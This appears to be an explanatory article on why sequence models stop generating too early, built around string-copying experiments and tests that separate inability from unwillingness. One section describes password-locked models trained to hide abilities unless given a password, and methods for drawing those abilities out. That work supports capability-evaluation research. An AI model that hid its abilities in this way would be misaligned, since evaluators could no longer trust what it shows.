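# When sequence models stop too early: premature end-of-sequence termination

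## How a sequence model decides to stop

A sequence model is a program that writes text, or any other string of symbols, one piece at a time. The output has no preset length. Generation ends when the model emits a special symbol from its vocabulary called the stop token, usually abbreviated EOS for "end of sequence". Termination is premature when the model emits the stop token, or a filler symbol that does the same job, before completing the output the task requires.

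A model that has learned to copy strings of up to 40 letters might, when given 45, copy the first 40 correctly and then emit the stop token. This example simplifies a real experiment. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained very small Transformers (the network design behind most current language models) to copy random strings of the letters a and b, between 31 and 40 letters long. On longer strings, the error rate rose quickly towards 1. Most of the wrong outputs were too short, but they mostly matched the start of the right answer. Only further tests, such as preventing the model from stopping, can show whether it is unable to produce the missing letters or merely stops before them.

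### Why the vocabulary needs a stop token

A sequence model writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step t, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already written, y_<t. A decoding algorithm picks one token and appends it to the output before the next step. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens at each step (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

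A sequence model assigns the stop token a probability in the same way as any word. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a toy corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "Sam" occurs twice and ends a sentence once, so a model that looks only at the preceding word gives the stop token a probability of 1/2 after "Sam". In a real corpus of questions about restaurants, the stop token has a probability of 0.68 after "food". A neural network replaces the counting with a learned function of all the preceding text, but it still learns when to stop from where its training texts ended.

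Without a stop token, the probabilities of strings of all lengths would not sum to 1. With a two-letter alphabet, the probabilities of the two strings of length one would sum to 1, those of the four strings of length two would also sum to 1, and so on. The model would then define a separate distribution for each length, with no way to compare the probabilities of strings of different lengths. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* therefore defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences whose last symbol is the stop symbol.

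Sequence models did not always include a stop token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the usual presentations of hidden Markov models, an older family of sequence models common in speech recognition, had none, and that language researchers began to insist on one in the late 1990s. The models of that period had few internal states and did not readily pick up patterns in length. Researchers kept the convention when they moved to neural networks, which do pick up such patterns readily.

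### The stop probability

The probability that a model gives the stop token at one step is its stop probability:

h_t = p(EOS | x, y_<t)

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) derives that the end-of-sequence probability at a given step is the probability that the output consists of exactly the tokens written so far, given that it begins with them. For a model that has copied 40 of 45 letters, this probability should be zero.

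Suppose the decoding algorithm draws each token at random according to its probability, which is called sampling. The output survives step t with probability 1 − h_t, so the chance that it is still running after n tokens is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n).

When the stop probability depends on the text, each h_t in this product is the average stop probability at step t over all outputs that have not ended before then, weighted by how likely each output is.

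Small stop probabilities compound over a long output. If the probability is a constant 0.001 per step, a sampled output gets past 500 tokens with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. At 0.01 per step, the chance falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The stop probability can also rise suddenly. If it is 0.0001 for 40 steps and 0.95 at the next, about 5% of outputs continue past that step, and nearly all the others end there. The copying models look more like this second case, since they write correctly up to about the length of their longest training examples and then stop.

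Du and colleagues show that the product shrinks to zero as n grows, so that every output eventually ends, exactly when the stop probabilities add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. A stop probability of 1/(t + 1) meets this condition, because the chance of still running after n tokens is 1/(n + 1), which slowly goes to zero. A stop probability of 1/(e^t + 1), counting steps from zero, falls too fast, and about 30% of outputs never end. They also prove that sampling from a Transformer of fixed depth ends with probability 1, because the network's internal values stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes, which keeps the stop probability above some positive floor. That floor may be very small, though, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the output ends in the right place.

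### Greedy decoding

Many experiments on length use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The output then ends only when the stop probability h_t exceeds the probability of every other token. If h_t were 0.01 at every step, nearly all sampled outputs would end before 500 tokens, but greedy decoding would never stop as long as some other token always had a probability above 0.01. If h_t is instead 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 is spread thinly over dozens of plausible words, greedy decoding stops at once, while sampling would continue four times out of five. In copying, there is normally only one likely alternative to stopping, the next letter, so greedy decoding stops once h_t passes roughly one half.

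Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, compared how often sampling and greedy decoding fail to end. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary, on sentences from Wikipedia. Sampling always ended within 1,500 tokens. Greedy decoding from the simplest network did not end within that limit for about 12% of the opening phrases it was given to continue. With GPT-2 117M, a small Transformer that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, 37.91% of greedy outputs had not ended by 500 tokens.

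Top-k and nucleus sampling carry the same risk in principle, because they draw only from the most probable tokens and the stop token may never be among them, but the observed rates in the recurrent networks were at most 0.13%. A report of early or late stopping is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the decoding method.

### What training lengths teach about stopping

The training range is the span of input or output lengths that occurred in training. In the copying experiment, string lengths were spread evenly from 31 to 40 letters. One string in ten ended after 31 letters, one in nine of the rest ended after 32, and so on until half of those left ended after 39 and all the others after 40. A model that has learned to copy should ignore these frequencies and stop when the input runs out. But a model that stops when the input runs out or after 40 letters, whichever comes first, would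 behave the same way on every training example, so nothing in the data would penalise it. The two models would differ only on strings of 41 letters or more.

Accuracy can therefore collapse just beyond the range of training lengths. In *Sequence Length is a Domain* (2021), a copying model trained on lengths 11 to 15 scored 100% on those lengths and 0% on lengths 16 to 20. But in *Repeat After Me* (2024), a Transformer with a particular method of representing position trained on strings of at most 50 tokens and copied almost perfectly up to 1,000. The training data fit several rules, and the network's design affects which one it learns.

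### Right content and right ending

Newman and colleagues divide the task of writing longer sequences into producing the right content and ending at the right point. The most common score, exact match, tests both together. It gives credit only when every symbol matches the correct answer, so an output with 40 of 45 letters correct scores zero, as does one with 45 random letters.

The stop probability makes the mixture explicit. Let q_t be the probability of the correct token at step t, given that the model does not stop there. The chance that a sampled output matches an answer of n tokens exactly is then

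(q_1 × … × q_n) × ((1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_n) × h_(n+1)).

The first bracket depends only on the content, and the second only on where the output ends. For example, a copying model might have q_t = 0.999 at each of 45 steps, near-zero stop probabilities for the first 40, and a stop probability of 0.99 at step 41. The first bracket is then about 0.96, but the second is almost zero, so the chance of an exact match is below 1%.

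Newman and colleagues found both kinds of low score on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns commands such as "walk left twice" into a list of robot actions. They tested models on lists longer than those in training. A Transformer trained on lists of up to 36 actions scored 0.00 on exact match when its own stop token ended the output. When they set the stop token's probability to zero and cut the output at the correct length, it scored 1.00. A recurrent network trained on lists of up to 22 actions improved only from 0.16 to 0.18 with the same change. Exact match alone would not show that the Transformer had every action right while the recurrent network usually got some wrong.

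A sharp drop in exact match is equally consistent with early stopping and wrong copying. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports such a drop in pretrained models fine-tuned to copy strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stays near 100% and then falls abruptly past a length that differs from model to model. To distinguish the two causes, Zavoral and colleagues recorded separately whether each output was too short, whether it was too long, and whether it differed from the correct answer at any position the two shared. In the copying task, many outputs were too short but few differed at shared positions, which identified early stopping.

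### Other reasons an output ends short or wrong

Some answers are truncated for reasons unrelated to the stop token. Commercial systems set a maximum number of tokens, and an answer that reaches the limit breaks off wherever it is. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists separate labels for replies that end naturally, reach the token limit, fill the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once), or end in a refusal. OpenAI likewise distinguishes a natural stop from a reached limit and a content filter, but its "stop" label also covers text that hit a stop sequence supplied by the developer.

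The "natural end" label rules out an external cut-off, but the answer may still be incomplete. Anthropic warns of empty replies with this label, typically after the model receives a result from an external tool. One common cause is extra text that the developer inserts after every tool result. The conversation then shows the user speaking after each result, so the model ends its turn to fit the pattern.

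In Anthropic's system, the refusal label comes from safety classifiers, which check the exchange separately. A model can also refuse in ordinary words and then emit the stop token. That text is complete as a refusal, whether or not the decision to refuse was right.

A short output needs a different diagnosis if its content is also wrong. When Zavoral and colleagues asked for strings in reverse order, outputs for over-long inputs had errors from the start, so stopping later would not have corrected them. The same study also found outputs that ran too long. Models trained on several string tasks at once often copied a string of fewer than 31 letters correctly and then kept going, usually repeating the last letter a few times before adding random ones. The training range again pulled outputs towards familiar lengths, in this case by lengthening outputs for strings shorter than those in training.

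It is easy to check whether a copy is complete, but descriptions and essays have no single correct length, so whether they end too early depends on the request. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied image-captioning models fine-tuned on short captions. On a test set whose human-written descriptions average 26 words, the models wrote about ten. Their captions would have been complete under the original task and are premature only because the new task calls for detail.

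### Padding

Training software processes many sequences at once as rows of equal length, filling the empty places in shorter rows with a padding token. A model that writes from left to right has no use for padding after the stop token, because its output has already ended. Developers therefore normally exclude those positions from the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Otherwise, an answer of 20 tokens in a row of 500 would contribute 21 useful predictions, counting the stop token, and 479 predictions of padding. The stop token itself must stay in the loss, or the model never learns to end its output. If the same token serves as both stop token and padding, developers must keep its first occurrence in the loss and exclude only the later ones.

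Welleck and colleagues similarly gave each model a ten-token opening, padded short ones, and set the loss to zero over all ten positions. Some diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in any order, do train on stop tokens used as padding, and this creates a separate problem.

In a second version of their experiment, Zavoral and colleagues had the models write the copied string, then the letter c, then enough d's as padding to reach 70 symbols. Every training output had the same total length, so the position of the real stop token carried no information about the length of the string. On strings longer than 40 letters, the models still ended the copy too soon, and the letter c appeared where the stop token had appeared before.

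## What unable and unwilling mean, and which tests separate them

Zavoral and colleagues concluded that their copying models "do not hallucinate, but are unwilling", because the letters the models produced before stopping early were mostly correct. They suggested checking this by blocking the stop token but did not run that test, so the models may have been unable to continue. Experiments can distinguish unable from unwilling only if both words refer to what a model does under test.

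### Definitions by behaviour

A model is unwilling if it tends to stop even though a fair test can get it to produce the correct continuation. It is unable if it does not produce the correct continuation even when a fair test prevents it from stopping. Neither term implies that the model has desires or awareness. Both apply to a task at a particular length, so a model might be unwilling to write letter 41 of a copy and unable to write letter 400.

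These definitions resemble an old philosophical analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt it to language models. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying" for convenience and take no position on whether models are agents. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, and treat the decoding procedure as a background condition. Blocking the stop token therefore changes only the conditions, while retraining produces a different model.

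A fair test is harder to define. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hold that a model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, blocking the stop token in a copying test is fair, because it gives the model no letters. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the absence of a capability is difficult to show, since an untried prompt might bring it out. A verdict of "unable" is therefore always relative to the tests run so far.

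### When training on the stop token spoils the continuation

A model may fail when forced to continue even though the same architecture, trained differently on the same examples, could have learned to continue. Newman and colleagues describe how training on the stop token might cause this failure. To predict where a text ends, a network has to track how much it has written, which Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva call keeping an implicit counter. If that counter fits only the training lengths, it can disturb everything else the network stores.

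Newman and colleagues looked for such a counter in recurrent networks trained on strings of nested brackets. To close the right bracket, a network has to store which ones are open. It does this in its hidden state, a list of numbers it updates as it reads. The hidden states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. In networks trained with a stop token, the clusters were elongated, and the states moved from one end to the other as the string grew. On strings ten times longer than those in training, the states piled up at the tips of the clusters or left them altogether, and the networks often closed the wrong bracket. Networks trained on the same strings without a stop token showed much less of this.

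The breakdown looked different in SCAN, the robot-command task. Once the stop token became the most probable one, the recurrent network's hidden states stayed in the cluster associated with stopping. Newman and colleagues call this a length attractor. When forced to continue, the network tended to repeat its last action or add unrelated ones. One forced output included several jumps, although the command mentioned only walking.

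This explanation is still a hypothesis, based largely on two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, which in SCAN captured less than 30% of their variation. A model damaged in this way counts as unable, because it cannot continue in its current state. But fixing it would mean changing how it learns to stop, and might not require a larger network or a different design.

### Checking the prefix

The simplest test compares the output with the start of the correct answer. If a model given 45 letters writes 40, all correctly, the result favours "unwilling". Errors before the stop favour "unable". Guessing between a and b would produce 40 correct letters only about once in a trillion attempts, so luck doesn't explain the result. But a correct prefix is evidence only about the letters that the model wrote. A model that had learned a separate rule for each of the first 40 positions would produce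 the same prefix but have no rule for the 41st.

A wrong prefix can also mislead when the first output symbol depends on the end of the input. A model reversing 45 letters must begin with letter 45. If it reversed only the first 40, it would begin with letter 40, and its output would differ from the answer at about half the positions even though its 40 letters were in the right order. Zavoral and colleagues therefore caution that the prefix check may not be enough for reversal, and suggest a score that counts matching fragments wherever they occur.

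### Forced continuation

Forced continuation sets the stop token's probability to zero and rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each remaining token v then has the probability

p(v) / (1 − p(EOS)).

When v is the correct token, this is the content probability q_t from the formula for exact match.

Suppose a model trained on strings of up to 40 letters is copying a 45-letter string and has written the first 40. It then gives the stop token a probability of 0.90, the right letter 0.08 and the wrong letter 0.02, so greedy decoding stops. With the stop token blocked, the right letter has a probability of 0.08/(1 − 0.90) = 0.80 and the wrong one 0.20, so greedy decoding writes the right letter. If the model had instead given each letter 0.05, blocking the stop token would raise both to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The model is unwilling in the first case and unable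 in the second, but we can't tell which from the stop probability, because it is 0.90 in both.

The experimenter blocks the stop token until the output has 45 letters. Correct letters favour "unwilling" and wrong ones "unable", but a single string is weak evidence. Guessing gets five binary letters right one time in 32, and a model that repeated letter 40 five times would also succeed on one random string in 32. Either method would produce about three successes over 100 strings, so neither would explain 80.

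Harding and Sharadin propose a more specific check on whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. In the copying test, an experimenter could switch letter 43 of the input from a to b. If the model is copying, only letter 43 of the forced output should change.

When a model is forced to continue, failure is harder to interpret than success. Training never required the model to choose between a and b at step 41. From step 42 onwards, the output it reads is also longer than any it saw in training and may already contain an error. The model may have no general rule for copying, or it may have one that fails in these unfamiliar states. Training on the stop token may also have damaged the states, as in Newman and colleagues' explanation.

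The experimenter also has to block every symbol that can end the content. If the experimenter blocks only the stop token, a model with a padding token may fill the remaining places with padding. Zavoral and colleagues proposed blocking both tokens or, in the version of the task with visible padding, the letters c and d.

A forced output has no natural end, so the evaluator has to choose where to cut it. A length oracle cuts it at the correct or best-scoring length, which gives the model part of the answer. In SCAN, "turn left twice" means two left turns and "turn left thrice" means three. A model that ignored the last word and kept outputting left turns would get full marks on both commands after the cut. The problem is smaller in copying, because the length of a random string does not reveal its letters.

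Translations have no single correct length, so Newman and colleagues cut each one where it had the highest BLEU score, a measure of how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. They considered cuts within seven tokens of the human translation's length. Choosing the best of up to 15 cuts can raise the score even if the model's translations are no better.

### Comparison with a model trained without a stop token

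Newman and colleagues also trained models on the same examples with the stop token left out, and evaluated them with a length oracle. Such a model has no way to end its own output, but it also has no need to learn where the training texts ended. Comparing it with a standard model under forced continuation can help to explain a failure:

| Standard model, forced to continue | Model trained without a stop token | Most likely reading |
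|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The standard model is unwilling |
| Wrong | Right | The standard model is unable, and training on the stop token probably caused the damage |
| Wrong | Wrong | The standard model is unable, and the stop token is probably not the main cause |
| Right | Wrong | The standard model is unwilling, and the other model learned the task less well |

Both models are tested at positions beyond the training range, so the comparison controls for some of the unfamiliarity that makes forcing hard to interpret. But the two models have different parameters, so one model's success does not show that the other has the same ability. Training runs can also differ by chance. For SCAN, Newman and colleagues report the median of five runs.

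Leaving out the stop token may not remove all information about length. Newman and colleagues deleted final punctuation from their translation data because it could substitute for the token, and they suspected that subtler cues remained. Longer test items may also require something that neither model has learned. In the standard SCAN test, training examples have at most 22 actions, but a command such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24. About 80% of the test commands contain this pattern, which is absent from the training set, so failure on them may have nothing to do with stopping.

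### Reading the hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's hidden states. In the 45-letter case, it might predict at step 41 which letter comes next, or whether the copy is complete. If the probe succeeds, the network has stored the information needed to continue, which favours "unwilling". If it fails, that is only weak evidence for "unable", because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

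Newman and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a bracket string could end at each point, which is possible whenever no bracket is open. On the very long strings, the probe was right 90% to 97% of the time for networks trained with a stop token, and 92% to 100% for those trained without one. So the networks trained with a stop token still held most of the information about where a string could end, even though they had become much worse at predicting the right closing bracket.

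The main weakness of a probe is that it can find information the network doesn't use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports an example from six openly available models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. On a counting task, a linear probe could read the count at all four depths examined in each model, but interventions on the hidden states indicated that the models did not use this linear signal at the point where they produced their answer. Likewise, a probe might find the 41st letter in a copying model that cannot write it. A stronger test would be to change the stored letter and check whether the forced output changes.

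### Brief retraining

Another approach is to retrain the model on a few longer examples. The copying model could be retrained on a handful of strings of 41 to 45 letters and then tested on strings of 46 to 50. If a few examples are enough, the result favours "unwilling". If the model needs about as many as a new model would, the result favours "unable". But retraining may teach an ability instead of revealing one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before retraining, and that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases.

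Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during retraining. Their measure, the excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L_test.

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss is −log₂ p bits. EDL is small if the model reaches its final performance after very few examples, and large if it starts far below that level and improves slowly.

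*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of a pretrained model's performance gap.

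When a model stops too early, its total loss reflects both how well it has learned not to stop and how well it has learned which letter comes next. In the worked example, the right letter has a probability of 0.08 at step 41, which gives a loss of 3.64 bits. The high probability of stopping accounts for 3.32 bits, and uncertainty between the two letters for only 0.32. For the guessing model, which gives each letter 0.05, the figures are 3.32 bits and 1 bit. Most of the early improvement in either model could come from learning not to stop, so an experimenter needs to track the loss on the letters separately. Retraining only the output weights that score the stop token would also help, because the odds of a against b after any given text would stay fixed, and any correct letters that appeared would have to come from earlier learning.

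Password-locked models can be used to check how well retraining detects a hidden ability, because the experimenters know in advance that the ability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations, so needing hundreds of examples does not prove that an ability was absent. In a toy task, small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. These figures are only a rough guide to early stopping, because a password-locked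 model has practised the hidden behaviour in training, while the copying model has never written a 41st letter. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent and harder to bring out.

### Changing the decoding rule and asking again

Changing the decoding rule may lengthen the output without the need to block the stop token. A correct longer output favours "unwilling", and one with wrong letters favours "unable", but the new decoding rule can also cause errors. For example, raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling, makes the model less likely to stop but more likely to choose a wrong letter when it continues. At a temperature of 2, the stop probability in the worked example falls from 0.90 to 0.69, and the right letter's share of the remaining probability falls from 80% to 67%.

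Ordinary sampling would rarely reveal the ability either. If the original probabilities held at all five missing positions, a sampled output would contain all five correct letters with probability 0.08^5, or about three in a million. With the stop token blocked, the chance would be 0.80^5, or about 33%, and greedy decoding would get all five right every time.

These numbers limit what repeated attempts can prove. If a model never succeeds in K attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/K with 95% confidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 failed attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3%, and treats the probability of a correct answer as effectively zero. The copying model in the example would almost certainly fail in all 128 ordinary samples too, although blocking a single token would make it succeed often.

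If the model follows instructions, a user can also ask again in words. If it continues correctly after "please go on", that favours "unwilling". However, the request also tells the model that its first answer was incomplete, and naming the letter at which to resume spares it some of the counting. Asking for only the last five letters replaces the long task with a short one. If the model fails again, that favours "unable", but a different wording might have worked.

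In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained further models with password-protected abilities and compared methods of recovering them. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt and prefilling, which means writing the start of the answer for the model, worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters a network's internal values as it runs, was not effective. In the copying test, an experimenter could prefill the first 41 letters, but the model would then have only four left to copy, and guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

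## Copying strings longer than those in training

The copying experiment by Zavoral and colleagues grew out of *Sequence Length is a Domain*, an earlier paper by two of them, Variš and Bojar. They trained one-layer Transformers to edit strings made up of two different symbols, and then varied only the length of the strings. Each network learned one operation from 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 symbols. The operations were copying, reversing, adding a symbol at the end (push) or the beginning (unshift), and removing one from the end (pop) or the beginning (shift). The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the correct answer.

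| String length | Copy | Push | Shift | Unshift | Pop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 symbols | 62.6 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 11–15 symbols (training range) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 16–20 symbols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every network scored zero on the longer strings. On the shorter ones, the copy network scored 62.6% and the pop network 0.1%, even though both tasks require the same symbols in the same positions, except that pop ends one symbol sooner. The pop network may therefore have written the right symbols but ended in the wrong place, although exact match can't confirm this and each figure comes from a single network.

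Variš and Bojar concluded that the networks had not learned even these simple algorithms, which is more than exact match can show.

### The same effect in translation

Variš and Bojar also tested translation from English to Czech, where they measured output length. They sorted sentence pairs into bands by the length of the Czech side (1–10 tokens, 11–20, and so on up to 71–80) and trained a separate six-layer network on each band. The network trained on the matching band and one trained on all the data were the two best systems in every test band. Networks trained on short sentences produced short translations. The network trained on 71–80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had at most ten tokens. It also had the least training data, 0.4 million sentence pairs compared with 30.9 million in the shortest band, so length may not be the only reason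 for its low scores.

One test sentence describes a company that does not collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago. The network trained on 1–10 tokens left out the place and the date, which come last. The network trained on 51–60 tokens translated the sentence and then repeated most of it. In another sentence, a police spokeswoman reports that the perpetrators ended up in custody. The network trained on 1–10 tokens reduced this to a few words meaning roughly that the spokeswoman, whose name it misspelled, had talked to "her". It might have completed the first translation if it had continued, but the second was already wrong. Training on short outputs can change what a network writes as well as where it stops.

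Long sentences might be hard to translate because words far apart depend on each other. To separate that difficulty from length itself, Variš and Bojar joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51–60 tokens. They made three training sets, averaging six, three or two sentences per example. On test sentences of 51–60 tokens, networks trained on groups of two or three did about as well as a network trained on real long sentences. The network trained on groups of six did clearly worse, mainly on test sentences of more than 40 tokens. Much of the effect therefore comes from the length of the training outputs, but a network also needs some training on dependencies within longer sentences.

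Variš and Bojar also took a network trained on sentences of all lengths and continued its training on a single length band. It still got worse at other lengths, and it declined more on sentences longer than those in the band than on shorter ones.

### What the wrong copies contained

Zavoral and colleagues returned to string editing with even smaller networks, each with one layer and one attention head. An attention head lets each output position draw on selected positions in the input. The networks learned to copy a string, flip it (swapping a and b) or reverse it. Each training set had 28,000 pairs, with strings of either 21–30 or 31–40 letters. There are more than two trillion possible strings of 31–40 letters, so a network can't succeed on new strings in that range by memorising whole strings. The 2021 training sets, by comparison, covered about 44% of all possible strings of 11–15 symbols.

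Flipping and reversing failed as abruptly as copying once strings were longer than any in training. The flip networks, like the copy networks, mostly failed by writing correct letters and then stopping too early. Networks trained only to copy or only to flip made no prefix errors at any length tested, but reversed strings did have wrong prefixes.

The definition of a prefix error limits what this result proves. Zavoral and colleagues count an error only if neither the output nor the correct answer is the beginning of the other. An empty output would pass, so the prefix score doesn't measure how much of the string a network copied. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) reports accuracy separately for each quarter of the output, which would help show this. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) gives less detail. It tests copying on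 strings of up to 60 symbols, after training on fewer than 20, and counts an output as correct only if the whole string and the stop token are right.

A sharp drop in copying accuracy could also mean that a network has reached the limit of what it can represent. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* argues for such a limit. A network that computes with finite precision can distinguish only a limited number of prompts, and under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one output. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so beyond some length the network can't produce most of them from any prompt. For prompts of unlimited length, as in copying, the argument also needs an assumption about how finely the network can distinguish whole prompts.

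This limit can't explain where the small copying networks fail. Zavoral and colleagues used the same design for both training ranges, but networks trained on 21–30 letters failed just past 30, while those trained on 31–40 failed just past 40. A network of this size can therefore copy 35 letters, but whether it does depends on the lengths it was trained on.

Copy and flip networks trained on 31–40 letters also often made few or no errors on shorter strings, ending their outputs at positions where no training output had ended. They must have been using the end of the input as a cue. The ability to handle shorter strings usually appeared late, after accuracy within the training range had stopped improving. The results on short and long strings fit the rule of stopping at the end of the input or at the longest training length.

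### A visible end marker

The early ending is not specific to the stop token, which appears once in each output and has no counterpart among the letters of the input. The networks ended the copy just as early in the padded task, where a visible c and a row of d's fill every output to 70 symbols.

The padded version also rules out unfamiliar positions as the explanation. In the original task, a network copying a 45-letter string has to write at positions 41 to 45, where no training output had any letters, and it might fail for that reason alone. In the padded task, every training output reached position 70, so all these positions were familiar.

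Padded copying should even be easier in one respect, because a network that copied symbol by symbol would handle any string length without having to detect where the letters end. Zavoral and colleagues padded the input in the same way as the output, so the correct answer is an exact copy of all 70 input symbols, including the c. But in training on strings of 31–40 letters, the c always came between positions 32 and 41, and every position from 42 to 70 held a d. A network could write d at all those positions without using the input and make no errors there in training.

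The padding did help in one case, when networks were trained on all three operations at once. In the original task, these networks had failed on short strings, often because they kept writing after a correct copy. Zavoral and colleagues suggest that such small networks may lack the capacity for three operations. But in the padded task, networks of the same size mostly handled short strings correctly, apart from a burst of errors at around 28 letters, so capacity is probably not the whole explanation. The visible c in the input may have made the end of the string easier to find.

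### Padding that ends too soon

The padded networks had a different problem with short strings. They copied the string correctly and began the padding, but emitted the stop token before the output reached 70 symbols. Zavoral and colleagues call this padding shortness.

In training, every output had a total of 70 symbols, and the string took up 31 to 40 of them. The padding therefore had between 70 − 40 = 30 and 70 − 31 = 39 symbols, counting the c. A ten-letter string needs 60 symbols of padding, which is far more than the network ever wrote in training. If it stops after the longest familiar padding, the total is

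10 + 39 = 49,

which is 21 short of 70. To reach 70, it would have to write an unfamiliar amount of padding. No output can contain the correct ten-letter copy, a familiar amount of padding and the familiar total.

Zavoral and colleagues found that padding lengths stayed close to those in training, even though the short test strings needed much more padding. Some outputs for very short strings ended even sooner, after 5 to 15 symbols of padding, which doesn't match any familiar length.

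In training, the stop token had always followed the 70th symbol, so a network that emits it after 49 symbols can't be relying only on the token's position in the output. It seems to track the length of the padding as well. Zavoral and colleagues cite a related result from Variš's doctoral thesis (2023), in which translation systems failed to transcribe long names even in sentences of familiar length. A familiar total length may therefore not be enough for correct output if one part is unusually long.

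Padding shortness became more common as training went on. At first it affected only very short strings, but it later spread to lengths closer to the training range. Over the same period, the networks got better at copying short strings, so a network that copied more accurately could be worse at ending its output in the right place.

### Why reversal fails from the first letter

To copy a string, a network reads input position 1 when writing output position 1, input position 2 when writing output position 2, and so on. These pairings are the same whatever the length of the string. To reverse a string of n letters, output position i has to take its letter from input position

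j = n + 1 − i,

so i + j = n + 1. The required pairings therefore change with every length.

With training strings of 31–40 letters, i + j is always between 32 and 41. It is 46 for a 45-letter string and 21 for a 20-letter string, so in both cases even the first letter requires a pairing that never occurred in training. By contrast, a network copying 45 letters can use 40 pairings from training before it needs a new one, and copying 20 letters requires no new pairings.

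This explains the main differences in the results. Networks trained to copy wrote correct prefixes for longer strings and often handled shorter ones, while networks trained to reverse failed on both. Reversal did not work on shorter strings at any stage of training, although accuracy within the training range kept improving. Zavoral and colleagues likewise suggest that the attention patterns for reversal depend heavily on length and are hard to learn from a narrow range of lengths.

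The reverse networks may also have been too shallow. Zavoral and colleagues compared their designs with programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a Transformer. Copy and flip need one layer in RASP, but reversal needs at least two, because the network has to work out the length of the string before it can find the right letter. All the reverse networks had only one layer, yet they reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy within the training range, so they may have learned a method that works only for those lengths. Zavoral and colleagues were still running deeper networks when they published, so their results don't show whether a second layer would help.

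Transformers can learn to copy and reverse strings much longer than those they first trained on if the training strings gradually get longer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models began with strings of 1 to 10 letters, then trained on their own outputs in repeated rounds until they could copy and reverse strings of more than 120 letters. Each round added longer examples, so the models never had to go from 10 letters to 120 in one step.

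### Are the copying models unwilling?

Zavoral and colleagues call their models "unwilling", but elsewhere they write more cautiously of an "inability (or unwillingness)" to handle longer strings. They also cite success on shorter strings as evidence that the networks learned part of the algorithm. But copying 20 letters uses only pairings that the networks had practised, so a network with a separate rule for each of the first 40 positions would also succeed on short strings, provided it could detect the end of the input.

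Blocking the stop token could distinguish such a network from one that has learned to copy in general, but no published follow-up appears to have tried this on the models Zavoral and colleagues trained. The closest evidence comes from SCAN, where Newman and colleagues forced other networks to continue.

The test would need a suitable baseline. Suppose a network copies 40 letters correctly and then, with the stop token blocked, guesses every missing letter. It would complete a 41-letter string correctly half the time and a 42-letter string a quarter of the time. If the test strings are spread evenly from 41 to 50 letters, the expected score is

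(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1024) / 10 ≈ 10%.

A rise in exact match from 0% to 10% would therefore not be evidence of a hidden ability. Strings of 46 to 50 letters would be a better test, because guessing would succeed on fewer than 1% of them.

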